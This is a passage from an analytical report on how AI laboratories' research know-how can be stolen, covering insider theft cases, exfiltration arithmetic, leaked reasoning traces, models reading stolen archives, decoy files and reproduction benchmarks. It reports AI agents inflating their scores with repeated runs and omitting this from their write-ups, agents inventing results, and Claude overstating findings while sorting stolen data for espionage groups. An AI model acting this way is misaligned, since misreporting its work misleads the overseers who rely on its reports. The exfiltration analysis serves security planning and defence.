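The experts ranked human intelligence (getting secrets by recruiting, pressuring or questioning people) as the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could use several of the 44 routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deceptive messages, tampered open-source software and former employees. These routes require little skill because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

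These rankings are based on the judgement of 20 people, not a count of actual thefts. Three of them specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research. The workshop took place in May 2025, before agents did most of the work. As late as February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development. The experts were therefore assessing laboratories whose know-how was still largely in people's heads, and a panel today might put more weight on attacks on files.

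An intelligence service might still rank human intelligence first, because recruiting an employee is also a way to get files, as Xu Yanjun tried to do at GE. If the company uses agents, the employee may not even need permission to see those files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access could reveal restricted information to unauthorized staff. This concern was emerging in 2025 and is more pressing now that companies run tens of thousands of agents.

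### Terabytes of transcripts and megabytes of summaries

A leading company's agents probably write a few terabytes of transcripts a week, and Dean assumed two terabytes for the weights of a leading model. Summaries are much smaller. If a company with 1,500 research projects kept a one-page summary of each, at 3 kilobytes a page, the whole set would be 4.5 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. Three terabytes of transcripts would be about 670,000 times larger.

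The table shows how long each would take to leave the company's network over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and under a limit of one gigabyte a day, which a company might impose on a sensitive system.

| What the thief copies | Size | At one gigabit per second | At one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week of raw transcripts | 3 terabytes | 6.7 hours | About 8 years |
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | About 5.5 years |
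| Transcripts of one 800-hour project | 0.5 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 12 hours |
| Summaries of 1,500 projects | 4.5 megabytes | 0.04 seconds | 6.5 minutes |

A daily limit on outgoing data makes it impractical to steal the weights or the complete transcripts. A thief copying the transcripts would keep falling further behind, because the company would produce more than 400 gigabytes of them a day. Compression would help the thief somewhat, since text may shrink to a quarter of its size, but weights hardly shrink at all. No workable limit would stop someone from taking the summaries, because researchers send each other files of that size all day.

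Thieves are therefore more likely to target summaries and notes, which are also quicker to read, than raw transcripts. A thief who needed details that the summaries leave out could use the summaries to choose a project and then return for its half a gigabyte of transcripts.

This arithmetic doesn't matter for an insight that fits in one sentence, such as the PaLM team's remedy for training instability. Its size never protected it from theft, so writing it down adds another copy to guard but changes the risk only a little.

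Records matter most for know-how that is too long to remember but short enough to copy unnoticed. Examples are the settings of every run that led to a new training method, or a list of 500 failed ideas with the reasons for dropping each one. To get the same material from people, a thief would have needed a lot of time with several cooperative researchers, who would have forgotten many of the details.

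### Linwei Ding and Google

In the best-documented theft from an AI company, the software engineer Linwei Ding used his ordinary access as a Google employee to take confidential documents. He copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. At 3 kilobytes a page, their text would come to only about 6 megabytes.

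Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. Prosecutors indicted him in March 2024, almost two years after the copying began.

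A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

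Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

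If a disorganised engineer could take 2,000 pages over 11 months, a careful one could presumably do better. But the case is little evidence of how useful such files are, since building a supercomputer also requires thousands of chips and people who can make them work together.

### Disputes over departing staff

AI companies have begun to sue each other over what departing employees take with them. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the trend to fierce competition for engineers and to the lack of other legal protection for AI technology.

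In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. Its *Complaint* (2025) accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's law on computer access and committing fraud. The company alleged that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to a new job at OpenAI. By February 2026 he also faced a criminal action, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*.

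xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI, only that eight employees had moved there at about the same time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed an amended version on June 15 and did not allow another. Asking a new employee about past work, she ruled, is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything.

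A larger dispute is still in court. Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026 over consumer devices rather than AI research, but the channels are the same. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports Apple's allegation that one of the men kept a company laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential files. OpenAI and both men deny the allegations.

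In October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. It also agreed to collect forensic images (exact copies of everything on a device) from 14 employees, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*.

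OpenAI countersued Apple on November 27. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), OpenAI alleges that a worker who spent six months there before returning to Apple stole documents. OpenAI had earlier said this person sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple denies the counterclaims, and its own case goes to trial on July 19, 2027.

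OpenAI also said that 400 people have left Apple to join it. The lawsuits concern files that a few of them may have taken, but the 400 bring a great deal of experience, most of which they can lawfully use. Expertise can therefore leave in bulk too, although hiring 400 people costs far more than copying a folder.

### An intrusion and an accidental release

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because the hacker had taken no information about customers. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and did not inform the FBI.

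The intrusion is probably the closest precedent for the theft of agents' transcripts, because the forum kept a written record of informal conversations that researchers might once have had in a corridor, and an outsider could copy that record. Outsiders learned of the intrusion only from a newspaper, more than a year later, so the public list of losses must be incomplete.

Companies can leak files without being attacked. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for its coding agent, Claude Code, by leaving a debugging file in a public release. Anthropic attributed the release to human error. The code revealed how the company had built the software that directs its models, though it did not include any model's weights. People quickly made copies, so Anthropic could not undo the release by removing the original file.

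### Logs that reveal more than their owners realise

People can also publish secrets that they cannot read. Providers hide their models' reasoning traces from users, partly to stop competitors from learning from them, but encrypted copies may remain in session logs, which programmers often post online. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered the text of 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks from public logs and found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information in it.

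Sessions from real users contained at least 95 of the credentials (62 keys for online services and 33 passwords). Some people had tried to remove private details before sharing a log, but they couldn't do this for the parts they couldn't read. In some cases, the personal information came from the model's memory of earlier sessions rather than from anything the user had typed in that one. Panfilov and colleagues reported the weakness to the providers and proposed fixes.

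The study found only about one credential for every 1,700 blocks, and it didn't look for research secrets. But a credential can give access to other files, and laboratories produce a great many transcripts. If one in 100,000 contained a working password or key, 50 million transcripts a week would contain 500 of them. Many would expire soon or open nothing important, but a thief who stole transcripts for the research notes could also get credentials that give access to much more.

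An outsider can learn a lot from such logs. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* describes how Cisco's security researchers studied prompt histories and coding sessions that hackers had exposed online by mistake. The researchers learned what the hackers were building, which AI tools they used and where they got stuck. One French-speaking hacker had scanned 9,180 machines and collected credentials and source code from 54 systems. From the logs, the researchers also judged this hacker to be a novice or intermediate developer.

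A rival that obtained a lab's transcripts could draw the same kinds of conclusions about the lab's projects, methods and staff. Nick Biasini of Cisco urges companies to log what AI agents do on their networks. This is sensible advice, because such a log may be the only way to detect a theft, but the log is also one more set of records the company has to protect.

### What the law protects

US law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily discover it, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The law firm Beck Reed Riden takes the view in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that model weights and private training methods comfortably meet this test.

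Employees may take their general skill and experience to a rival. California, where many leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. A researcher who has learned to recognise a harmless spike in the loss can use that judgement anywhere. But the exact settings of the last training run remain the company's secret, even if the researcher remembers them. American courts have likewise protected customer lists that former employees had memorised.

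In principle, a company can sue over a memorised secret as well as a stolen document, but the theft of a document is easier to prove. Ding uploaded files to an account in his own name, and a forensic image of a laptop can show when someone copied a file. Forensics can't establish what a researcher said in a job interview, and Lin's ruling leaves employers free to ask about past work.

Chatbot conversations can now serve as evidence. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* describes a suit in which Dorsia, a hospitality platform, accuses a former engineer of using a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival, and of ignoring the chatbot's warning that he would be "toast" if he took confidential information with him. A few years ago, he might have discussed the plan with a friend and left no record.

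Automated research strengthens a company's legal position in one respect, because more of its know-how sits in dated files. These can help prove what the company knew and when, and anyone who copies them risks leaving evidence. But the company must also show that it took reasonable measures to keep the secret, which could be difficult if every employee and agent can open every transcript. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk advise AI companies to give staff only the access their role requires. When someone leaves, the company should recover their devices, check the security logs and obtain a sworn statement that they have kept nothing.

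Evidence can disappear before a court sees it. In the Apple case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents sooner than usual and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. About three months after Apple sued, OpenAI promised not to use the disputed secrets. But Apple will wait a year for a trial, and some AI methods keep their value for only weeks.

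A lawsuit also requires a defendant whom the court can reach. Trade-secret law gives a company leverage over a competitor in the same state, which has money to lose and employees whose laptops a court can order examined. The company has very little leverage over a foreign intelligence service, which may never reveal that it has the files.

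## Using language models to read stolen documents

A spy who copies ten terabytes of text from an AI company has far more than any team of people could read. Before language models, this gave victims some protection, because the few valuable pages were hard to find among the rest. The protection was limited, though, because thieves never had to read everything. Su Bin looked through a list of file names and marked the ones that mattered. Searching a large collection could still be slow. According to CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, journalists investigating the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, needed more than a year to work through millions of documents, even with software that converted scanned pages to text, sorted them and made them searchable.

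Both efforts depended on people who knew the subject well enough to recognise what mattered. A language model can supply some of that knowledge, so a thief may now need fewer experts and much less time.

### What a model does with an archive

Ordinary software usually splits the files into passages first and indexes them. A simple index matches words, while a more elaborate one also matches meaning. To do this, a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. A search for failed training runs may then also find notes about loss spikes that never use the word "failed".

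A language model can then sort passages by topic and rank them by how useful they look. It can work out which files are versions of the same script, summarise a project, or answer a question from the passages a search returns. Used as an agent, it can follow up on what it finds. For example, if it reads in a note that a run "used the v3 mix", it can search for the file that defines the mix.

### The cost of reading ten terabytes

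A token is about four bytes of plain text, so ten terabytes is about 2.5 trillion tokens. A leading company's agents might write that much in three or four weeks. If a model costs $1 per million tokens it reads, reading the archive once costs $2.5 million. The table compares this with smaller jobs and with one person reading 300 three-kilobyte pages a day, 250 days a year.

| Material | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million | Time for one person |
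|---|---|---|---|
| All ten terabytes | 2.5 trillion | $2.5 million | 44,000 years |
| The 1% that a search selects | 25 billion | $25,000 | 440 years |
| Transcripts of one 800-hour project | 125 million | $125 | 2.2 years |
| One-page summaries of 1,500 projects | 1.1 million | About $1 | 5 days |

The price of $1 is a round number, and small models cost less while the strongest cost more. The full pass would cost $250,000 at 10 cents per million tokens and $25 million at $10. Text that the model writes costs extra. An index that matches meaning would add $50,000 at 2 cents per million tokens, because a small model has to process the whole archive once. A keyword index avoids most of that expense but misses passages that use different words.

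Even so, searching first makes the job affordable for many more attackers. A full pass at $1 exceeds the $1 million budget that RAND gives its third class of attacker, a team of ten professionals, but fits within the $10 million budget of the fourth class, which has state support. A search cuts the cost to less than $100,000, which the team of ten could easily afford. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for a model to read one project. The summaries hardly require a model, since a person could read them in a week.

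Some thieves don't pay for the models they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that give software access to a model and bill its use to the key's owner. A large company could easily overlook a $125 charge, though most owners would presumably notice one of $2.5 million.

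### What attackers have done with stolen data

Attackers were already using models to value stolen data in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a criminal who let Claude decide which data to take from victims, then used it to analyse the stolen financial records and work out how much ransom to demand.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had automated much of its spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that, in an attack on a technology company, the group told Claude to query databases, identify proprietary information and sort its findings by intelligence value. In the report's example of a database extraction, Claude worked for two to six hours, and the human operator reviewed the results in 5 to 20 minutes.

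Anthropic could observe the group's use of Claude directly, including the instructions to sort the data. It also inferred that Claude was analysing stolen material, not writing explanations for people, because Claude took in far more text than it produced. That ratio is consistent with sorting, but it is only weak evidence of how well Claude sorted the material. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as critical discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

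The 2026 report describes the closest published case to the theft of research know-how. A Russian espionage group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group spent several days reverse engineering the kit, working out the system's architecture, parts list and suppliers, and learning about an unannounced product. Anthropic credits the reverse engineering to the group. Because the group used AI throughout its operations, a model probably did much of this work, but that is an inference.

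Another attacker, working alone, built a search engine for stolen databases. It had tens of millions of rows, ranked its results and matched people's records across leaks. Names and identity numbers are much easier to match than research ideas, but a few years ago a project like this would probably have taken a team.

Some of the attackers barely understood the systems they had broken into and relied on Claude to find the valuable data. Shao (2026) points out in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that this makes less obvious targets worth attacking. By the same reasoning, a small AI start-up's research records could attract thieves who would once have ignored them. In the cases Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

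Thieves are already taking the kinds of files that AI research produces. SecurityBrief reported in 2026 that Google had investigated an attack on a company that generates media with AI. The thieves took source code, prompts, model scripts and agent skills (reusable instructions for agents) and used them for extortion. Unlike a rival, an extortionist doesn't have to understand the files and only has to know what the victim would pay to keep them private.

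Published cases are an uneven sample. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or may have done so. It grades the evidence as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. The grades cover only whether attackers used AI, so even a confirmed case may include no evidence about who read the stolen files. After a hacker took 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, OpenAI said that its tools had refused the hacker's requests. According to Dataconomy, the hacker's plans for the data remained unknown.

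A model provider can observe only what people do with its own models. An intelligence service could read stolen files with an open-weight model on its own computers, and no provider would have a record of it. Providers' threat reports are therefore likely to omit the most careful groups that use models to read stolen files.

### How much a model finds

Lawyers have the most experience of searching large archives under pressure, because each side in a lawsuit may have to find every relevant document among thousands or millions. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's test on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. The generative AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents (its recall), and 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant (its precision). An established process, in which older software selected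 documents and junior lawyers made the final decision, achieved 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

Cormack and Grossman nevertheless consider the two about equally good, because the junior lawyers' decisions lowered the older process's recall. An expert's judgement counted as correct, and the lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant. The expert rejected 61% of the documents the lawyers had accepted. Legal reviewers commonly disagree like this, so part of a tool's measured error is a difference of opinion about relevance.

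Cormack and Grossman also found that a ten-year-old type of classifier did about as well as generative AI after training on 2,000 documents that the lawyers had labelled. Other software took less than an hour to convert the documents to numbers, and the classifier then ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware. They developed this method, so they have an interest in the result, but it weakens the claim that language models made bulk reading possible. The main advantage of a language model is that a thief can describe the target in words instead of finding people who know enough to label 2,000 examples.

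Low precision is a serious problem when valuable pages are rare. The expert judged a sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The AI tool's scores imply that it found 64 of these but also selected about 160 of the 927 irrelevant ones, or 17%. Suppose one in 100,000 of the stolen archive's 3.3 billion pages is valuable. At the same rates, the tool would find about 29,000 of the 33,000 valuable pages, but it would also select about 575 million worthless ones. The thief would have to filter the results repeatedly, with a more precise question each time.

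Precision can be higher than this. Cormack and Grossman cite a 2009 test on 569,034 emails in which only 0.3% to 1.5% of the messages were relevant to a given topic. Software-assisted review still achieved results ranging from 67.3% precision with 86.5% recall to 88.4% precision with 69.2% recall. A thief with a well-defined question, such as which optimiser the company uses, can expect much higher precision than one who searches for anything important.

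Newsrooms had to search for things they couldn't define when the US government released more than three million files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2026, Gretel Kahn of the Reuters Institute interviewed editors about their methods. The New York Times built tools to scan and label all the pages and search them by meaning, but its reporters treated the results as tips to verify. They started with about 30 names and a set of questions from years of earlier reporting. Kirsten Danis of the Times said the main difficulty was "finding the unknowns". A BBC listener found one important email by searching for initials, shortened names and places.

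A rival laboratory has a similar advantage to the reporters', because it can search the stolen documents for the problems its own researchers have failed to solve. A method that answers a question nobody at the laboratory has thought of is harder to find, but may be worth more.

### How often the answers are right

Finding one document may not be enough, because the answer to a technical question may depend on several. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 362 questions about collections of workplace documents totaling 372 million tokens. Each answer was a single number that the agent had to find or calculate from several files. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 59.4% correctly, the best result, and GPT-5.5 answered 54.7%. Two small, cheap models from the Qwen family scored 11.3% and 3.0%, so a thief who uses a cheap model to save money may get few correct answers.

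The open model GLM-5.1 answered 50.0% correctly, which suggests that a thief who avoids commercial providers for secrecy loses some accuracy, but not most of it. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) found that even small models on newsroom hardware cited their sources accurately, but how often they made things up varied greatly with the model and the documents.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from the software company Databricks, has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Agents based on leading models of early 2026 averaged 34.1%. Converting the pages into a more structured form beforehand raised the agents' scores by a relative 16.1% on average. Many of the bulletins are scans with complicated tables. Agents' transcripts would avoid this difficulty because they are text from the start.

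These scores probably understate what a thief could do now. Both tests used models older than the strongest current ones. Guo and colleagues also made their test harder by removing questions that three models had all answered correctly and rewriting others so that simple searches would fail. A thief can ask easier questions and repeat them.

But a thief can't check the model's answers against an answer key. If a plan depends on five answers, each with a 59.4% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five are right only about 7% of the time. At 95% accuracy per answer, the chance rises to 77%. Errors are not always independent, though. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) warns that an agent's early misclassification can shape its later searches and affect hundreds of decisions.

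### Omissions, old versions and invented links

Summaries of long records tend to leave things out. *Gavel* (2026) compared models' summaries of legal cases with checklists of what they should contain. As the cases grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, the recall of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 63.6% to 47.9%, while its precision rose slightly, from 63.4% to 68.1%. Its summaries of the longest cases were no less reliable in what they included, but they left out more than half of the expected information, and a thief who read only the summary couldn't tell.

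Models also add claims that the documents don't support. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools from mid-2025 on up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported claim. The tools often presented someone's opinion as fact or described a document's purpose without evidence. They rarely invented names or numbers. The error rate is rough because the sample is small and one person checked all the responses.

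A model reading a stolen research archive could mistake one agent's guess about why a run failed for the company's settled view. It might also connect unrelated events, for example by crediting an improvement to a code change made the same day when the real cause was new data. Such an explanation can look convincing. The logs may contain enough evidence to refute it, but the thief would have to know to ask for it.

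Conflicting versions can be especially misleading, because a research project may leave hundreds of near-identical scripts. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from the documentation of Node.js, a common programming tool. When asked about a function in version 15.14.0, a standard search system also retrieved passages from versions 14 and 16, which described the function's status differently, and the model gave the wrong answer. The latest script in a stolen archive may not be the best one, since an agent may have tried a change and abandoned it.

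Other context, such as a decision people made in conversation, was never recorded in the files. A model can't recover it by reading them, although it may offer a plausible guess. A thief with enough chips can test some of these guesses by running the code, which is more reliable than asking the model again.

### Decoy documents

Because thieves depend on search, companies can plant files for the search to find. *Contextual Chart Generation for Cyber Deception* (Nguyen, Liebowitz and Nepal, 2024) describes honeyfiles, fake documents that mimic sensitive ones to attract intruders and reveal their presence. No employee has a reason to open a honeyfile, so any access to it is suspicious. These alarms are more useful against bulk theft, because someone who copies a whole folder copies the decoys too.

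A decoy can also mislead whoever reads it later. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) recommends writing honeyfiles about the same topics as the real documents, so that an intruder's searches return them. A fake report of a successful training method could waste weeks of a rival's computing time. If half of the promising results in an archive were fake and the thief couldn't tell which, the thief would waste half of the follow-up experiments.

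Language models have made convincing text easy to produce. Nguyen and colleagues found convincing charts harder to produce, because the image models of 2024 tended to generate unreadable labels and unconvincing data, but research records consist mostly of text and code. A thief using a language model might still find that a supposed breakthrough has no code history, or that no later project uses it. A company would have to fake the whole project to get past such checks, which its own agents could probably do.

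The larger difficulty is that those agents search the same archive for their real work. An agent that relied on a decoy could waste the company's computing time instead of the thief's. The company would have to give its agents a list of the fake files, and a thief who found the list could discard every decoy at once.

### Agents' records compared with email and chat

Research agents mostly write things out in full. Their logs list settings, results and file names in regular formats, so a thief can answer many questions without a language model. For example, ordinary software could find every run whose loss fell below a chosen value. Human email is much less explicit. People use nicknames, refer to unrecorded conversations and leave out what the recipient already knows, which is why the BBC listener had to try initials and shortened names.

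But agents repeat themselves far more than people do. An agent that opens the same script 50 times may leave 50 copies of it in the transcript. Software can remove exact copies cheaply. If four-fifths of the archive were duplicates, removing them would cut the cost of a full reading, at $1 per million tokens, from $2.5 million to $500,000. Near-copies are harder to handle, because the one changed line may be the discovery or a mistake that the agent corrected an hour later.

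Ten excited replies to a chat message are a good sign that it matters. A thief reading agents' logs has to look for other signs, such as whether later projects adopted a change or whether a supervisor gave it more computing power.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for its security tests, which shows that machine-written records can be searched at that scale. Anthropic knew what kind of event it was looking for and could ask its own staff about unclear cases. A thief with equally specific questions would probably find agents' records easier to search than human email. But a single message from a senior researcher may be more useful than thousands of pages of logs if the thief wants to know which results the company came to believe.

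## Whether the records work without the agent that made them

The agent that wrote a stolen file ran on a particular model, used the company's internal tools and tested its ideas on the company's data and chips. The thief may not have these, and how useful the file is without them depends on what the thief wants to do with it.

Suppose an archive shows that a new optimiser cuts the cost of training by 20%. A thief who understands this result can explain what changed, why it helped and what else the agent tried. Reproducing it means running the same recipe and getting the same saving. Transferring it means getting a saving on the thief's own model, with their own data and chips. Extending it means finding an improvement that the company missed. A good reader needs little else to understand the result, but reproducing, transferring or extending it takes computing power and working code.

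### Hints from the speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, is the most direct test of reproduction from notes. It uses the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest on which Prime Intellect based its experiment. The original contest counts minutes of training, while Prime Intellect's version counts steps. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three and published the training script for every record.

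The benchmark has 19 tasks. In each, an agent gets the script behind one record and has to match the next record. It may also get a hint about what changed, as pseudocode (an outline of the program), a prose description or a short paper. The agent is in a similar position to a thief who has a rival's old code and a summary of the latest improvement, but not the new code.

The score is the fraction of speedup recovered, or FSR:

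FSR = (t_i − t'_{i+1}) / (t_i − t_{i+1})

Here t_i is the training time of the record the agent starts from, t_{i+1} is that of the next human record, and t'_{i+1} is the time the agent achieves. An agent that matches the next record scores 1, and one that saves no time scores 0. For example, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that an optimiser called Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An agent that started from the 31.4-minute record and reached 28.8 minutes would score (31.4 − 28.8) / (31.4 − 24.9) = 2.6 / 6.5 = 0.40, or 40% of the speedup.

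Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 and organised each model's attempts in five ways. The table gives the lowest and highest average across those five.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
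| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. The right hint could more than double that, but even the best agent recovered less than half. For o3-mini, pseudocode was much more useful than prose or a paper, probably because it is closest to the code the agent had to write.

More text didn't always help. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module released in August 2024 that may not have been in the models' training data. When Zhao and colleagues added an article explaining the module with examples, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%.

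In another experiment, mistakes also accumulated when o3-mini had to build each record on its own previous script. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human script, it had recovered about 60% of the second. A thief can avoid this problem by taking the working code at every stage, not only the summaries.

### What models achieved in 2026

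These results are now out of date. In Prime Intellect's speedrun of August 2026, agents got no hints. The share of the gap they closed is calculated like the FSR, but with steps in place of minutes. Besides Fable 5's 81.7%, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 52.2% for Kimi K3 and 35.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 matters most here because it is an open model, which a thief can run on private computers, and it did almost as well as Opus 5.

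The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. The 2026 agents had up to eight days per run, while the 2025 agents took about ten hours on average. The newer models may also have learned some of the contest's tricks from their training data. Still, an agent that closes half the gap by itself presumably needs much less from a stolen file than o3-mini did.

*D2K-Bench* (2026), the closest recent test of written hints, tested on 26 tasks whether agents could turn experts' designs into fast GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. Hints raised the share of results that were both correct and fast at each of three speed thresholds. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced correct kernels for all 26 tasks with and without hints, so hints could improve only the speed of their kernels.

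But correct code can still be slow. The experts' kernels ran 2.33 times as fast as Fable 5's first correct ones. A thief who rebuilds a method from notes may have a working copy that costs too much to run, and may not know how much faster the original was unless the notes give its speed.

### A training method that agents couldn't match

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is closer to the work of an AI company. Agents try to invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. The first method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

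Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but the method made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

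Epoch AI then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Both showed signs of having memorised its details, much like a thief who has read the secret. They did better but did not fully solve the task. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO and deriving its own method from it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the original result.

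Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them. So a description of a method may not be enough for a thief, even one with a leading model to implement it. But a research archive contains more than a paper. If Fable 5.1 had had the original researchers' logs, it might have learned whether they too had bad early results and which change fixed them. It could also have run their code instead of writing its own. The study covers only one method, and it is better evidence about stolen papers and summaries than about stolen archives.

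It also gives a reason not to trust summaries. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A thief who had only the write-ups might use a lot of computing time on methods that did almost nothing, while one with the transcripts could find out why the scores were so high.

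### Research packaged for other agents

A thief can use the records more easily if the company has already organised them for agents. Liu and colleagues propose a format for this, called the agent-native research artifact. It is a folder containing the project's claims and reasoning, its code with every setting explained, a tree of everything the researchers tried, and the raw results. Links connect each claim to the code and evidence behind it. An agent can fill the folder at the end of each working session by picking out the decisions and dead ends from the transcript.

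Liu and colleagues tested understanding with 450 questions about 30 papers and research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question twice, once from the package and once from a paper or similar write-up along with any available code.

| Subject of the question | Paper and code | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Main results and methods | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| Settings and other details | 67.8% | 92.6% |
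| Failed attempts | 15.7% | 81.4% |

The largest gain was on failed attempts, which the ordinary write-ups hardly covered. A thief who wants to know what a company has ruled out therefore has good reason to look for the failure records.

Reproduction improved much less. On 150 tasks from 15 papers, the package raised the success rate by 4.9 percentage points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones, which depend more on details that papers omit. The agent with the package did better on eight papers, tied on five and did worse on two. The agent without the package already had the researchers' code, so there was less room for better notes to help.

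The real advantage could be even smaller, because Liu and colleagues built the packages partly from experts' lists of what each reproduction required, and the judge graded the agents against the same kind of requirements. Agents invented results in three of the 30 runs, one with the package and two without. A thief's agent could likewise falsely report that it had reproduced a stolen method.

### When old failures mislead a stronger agent

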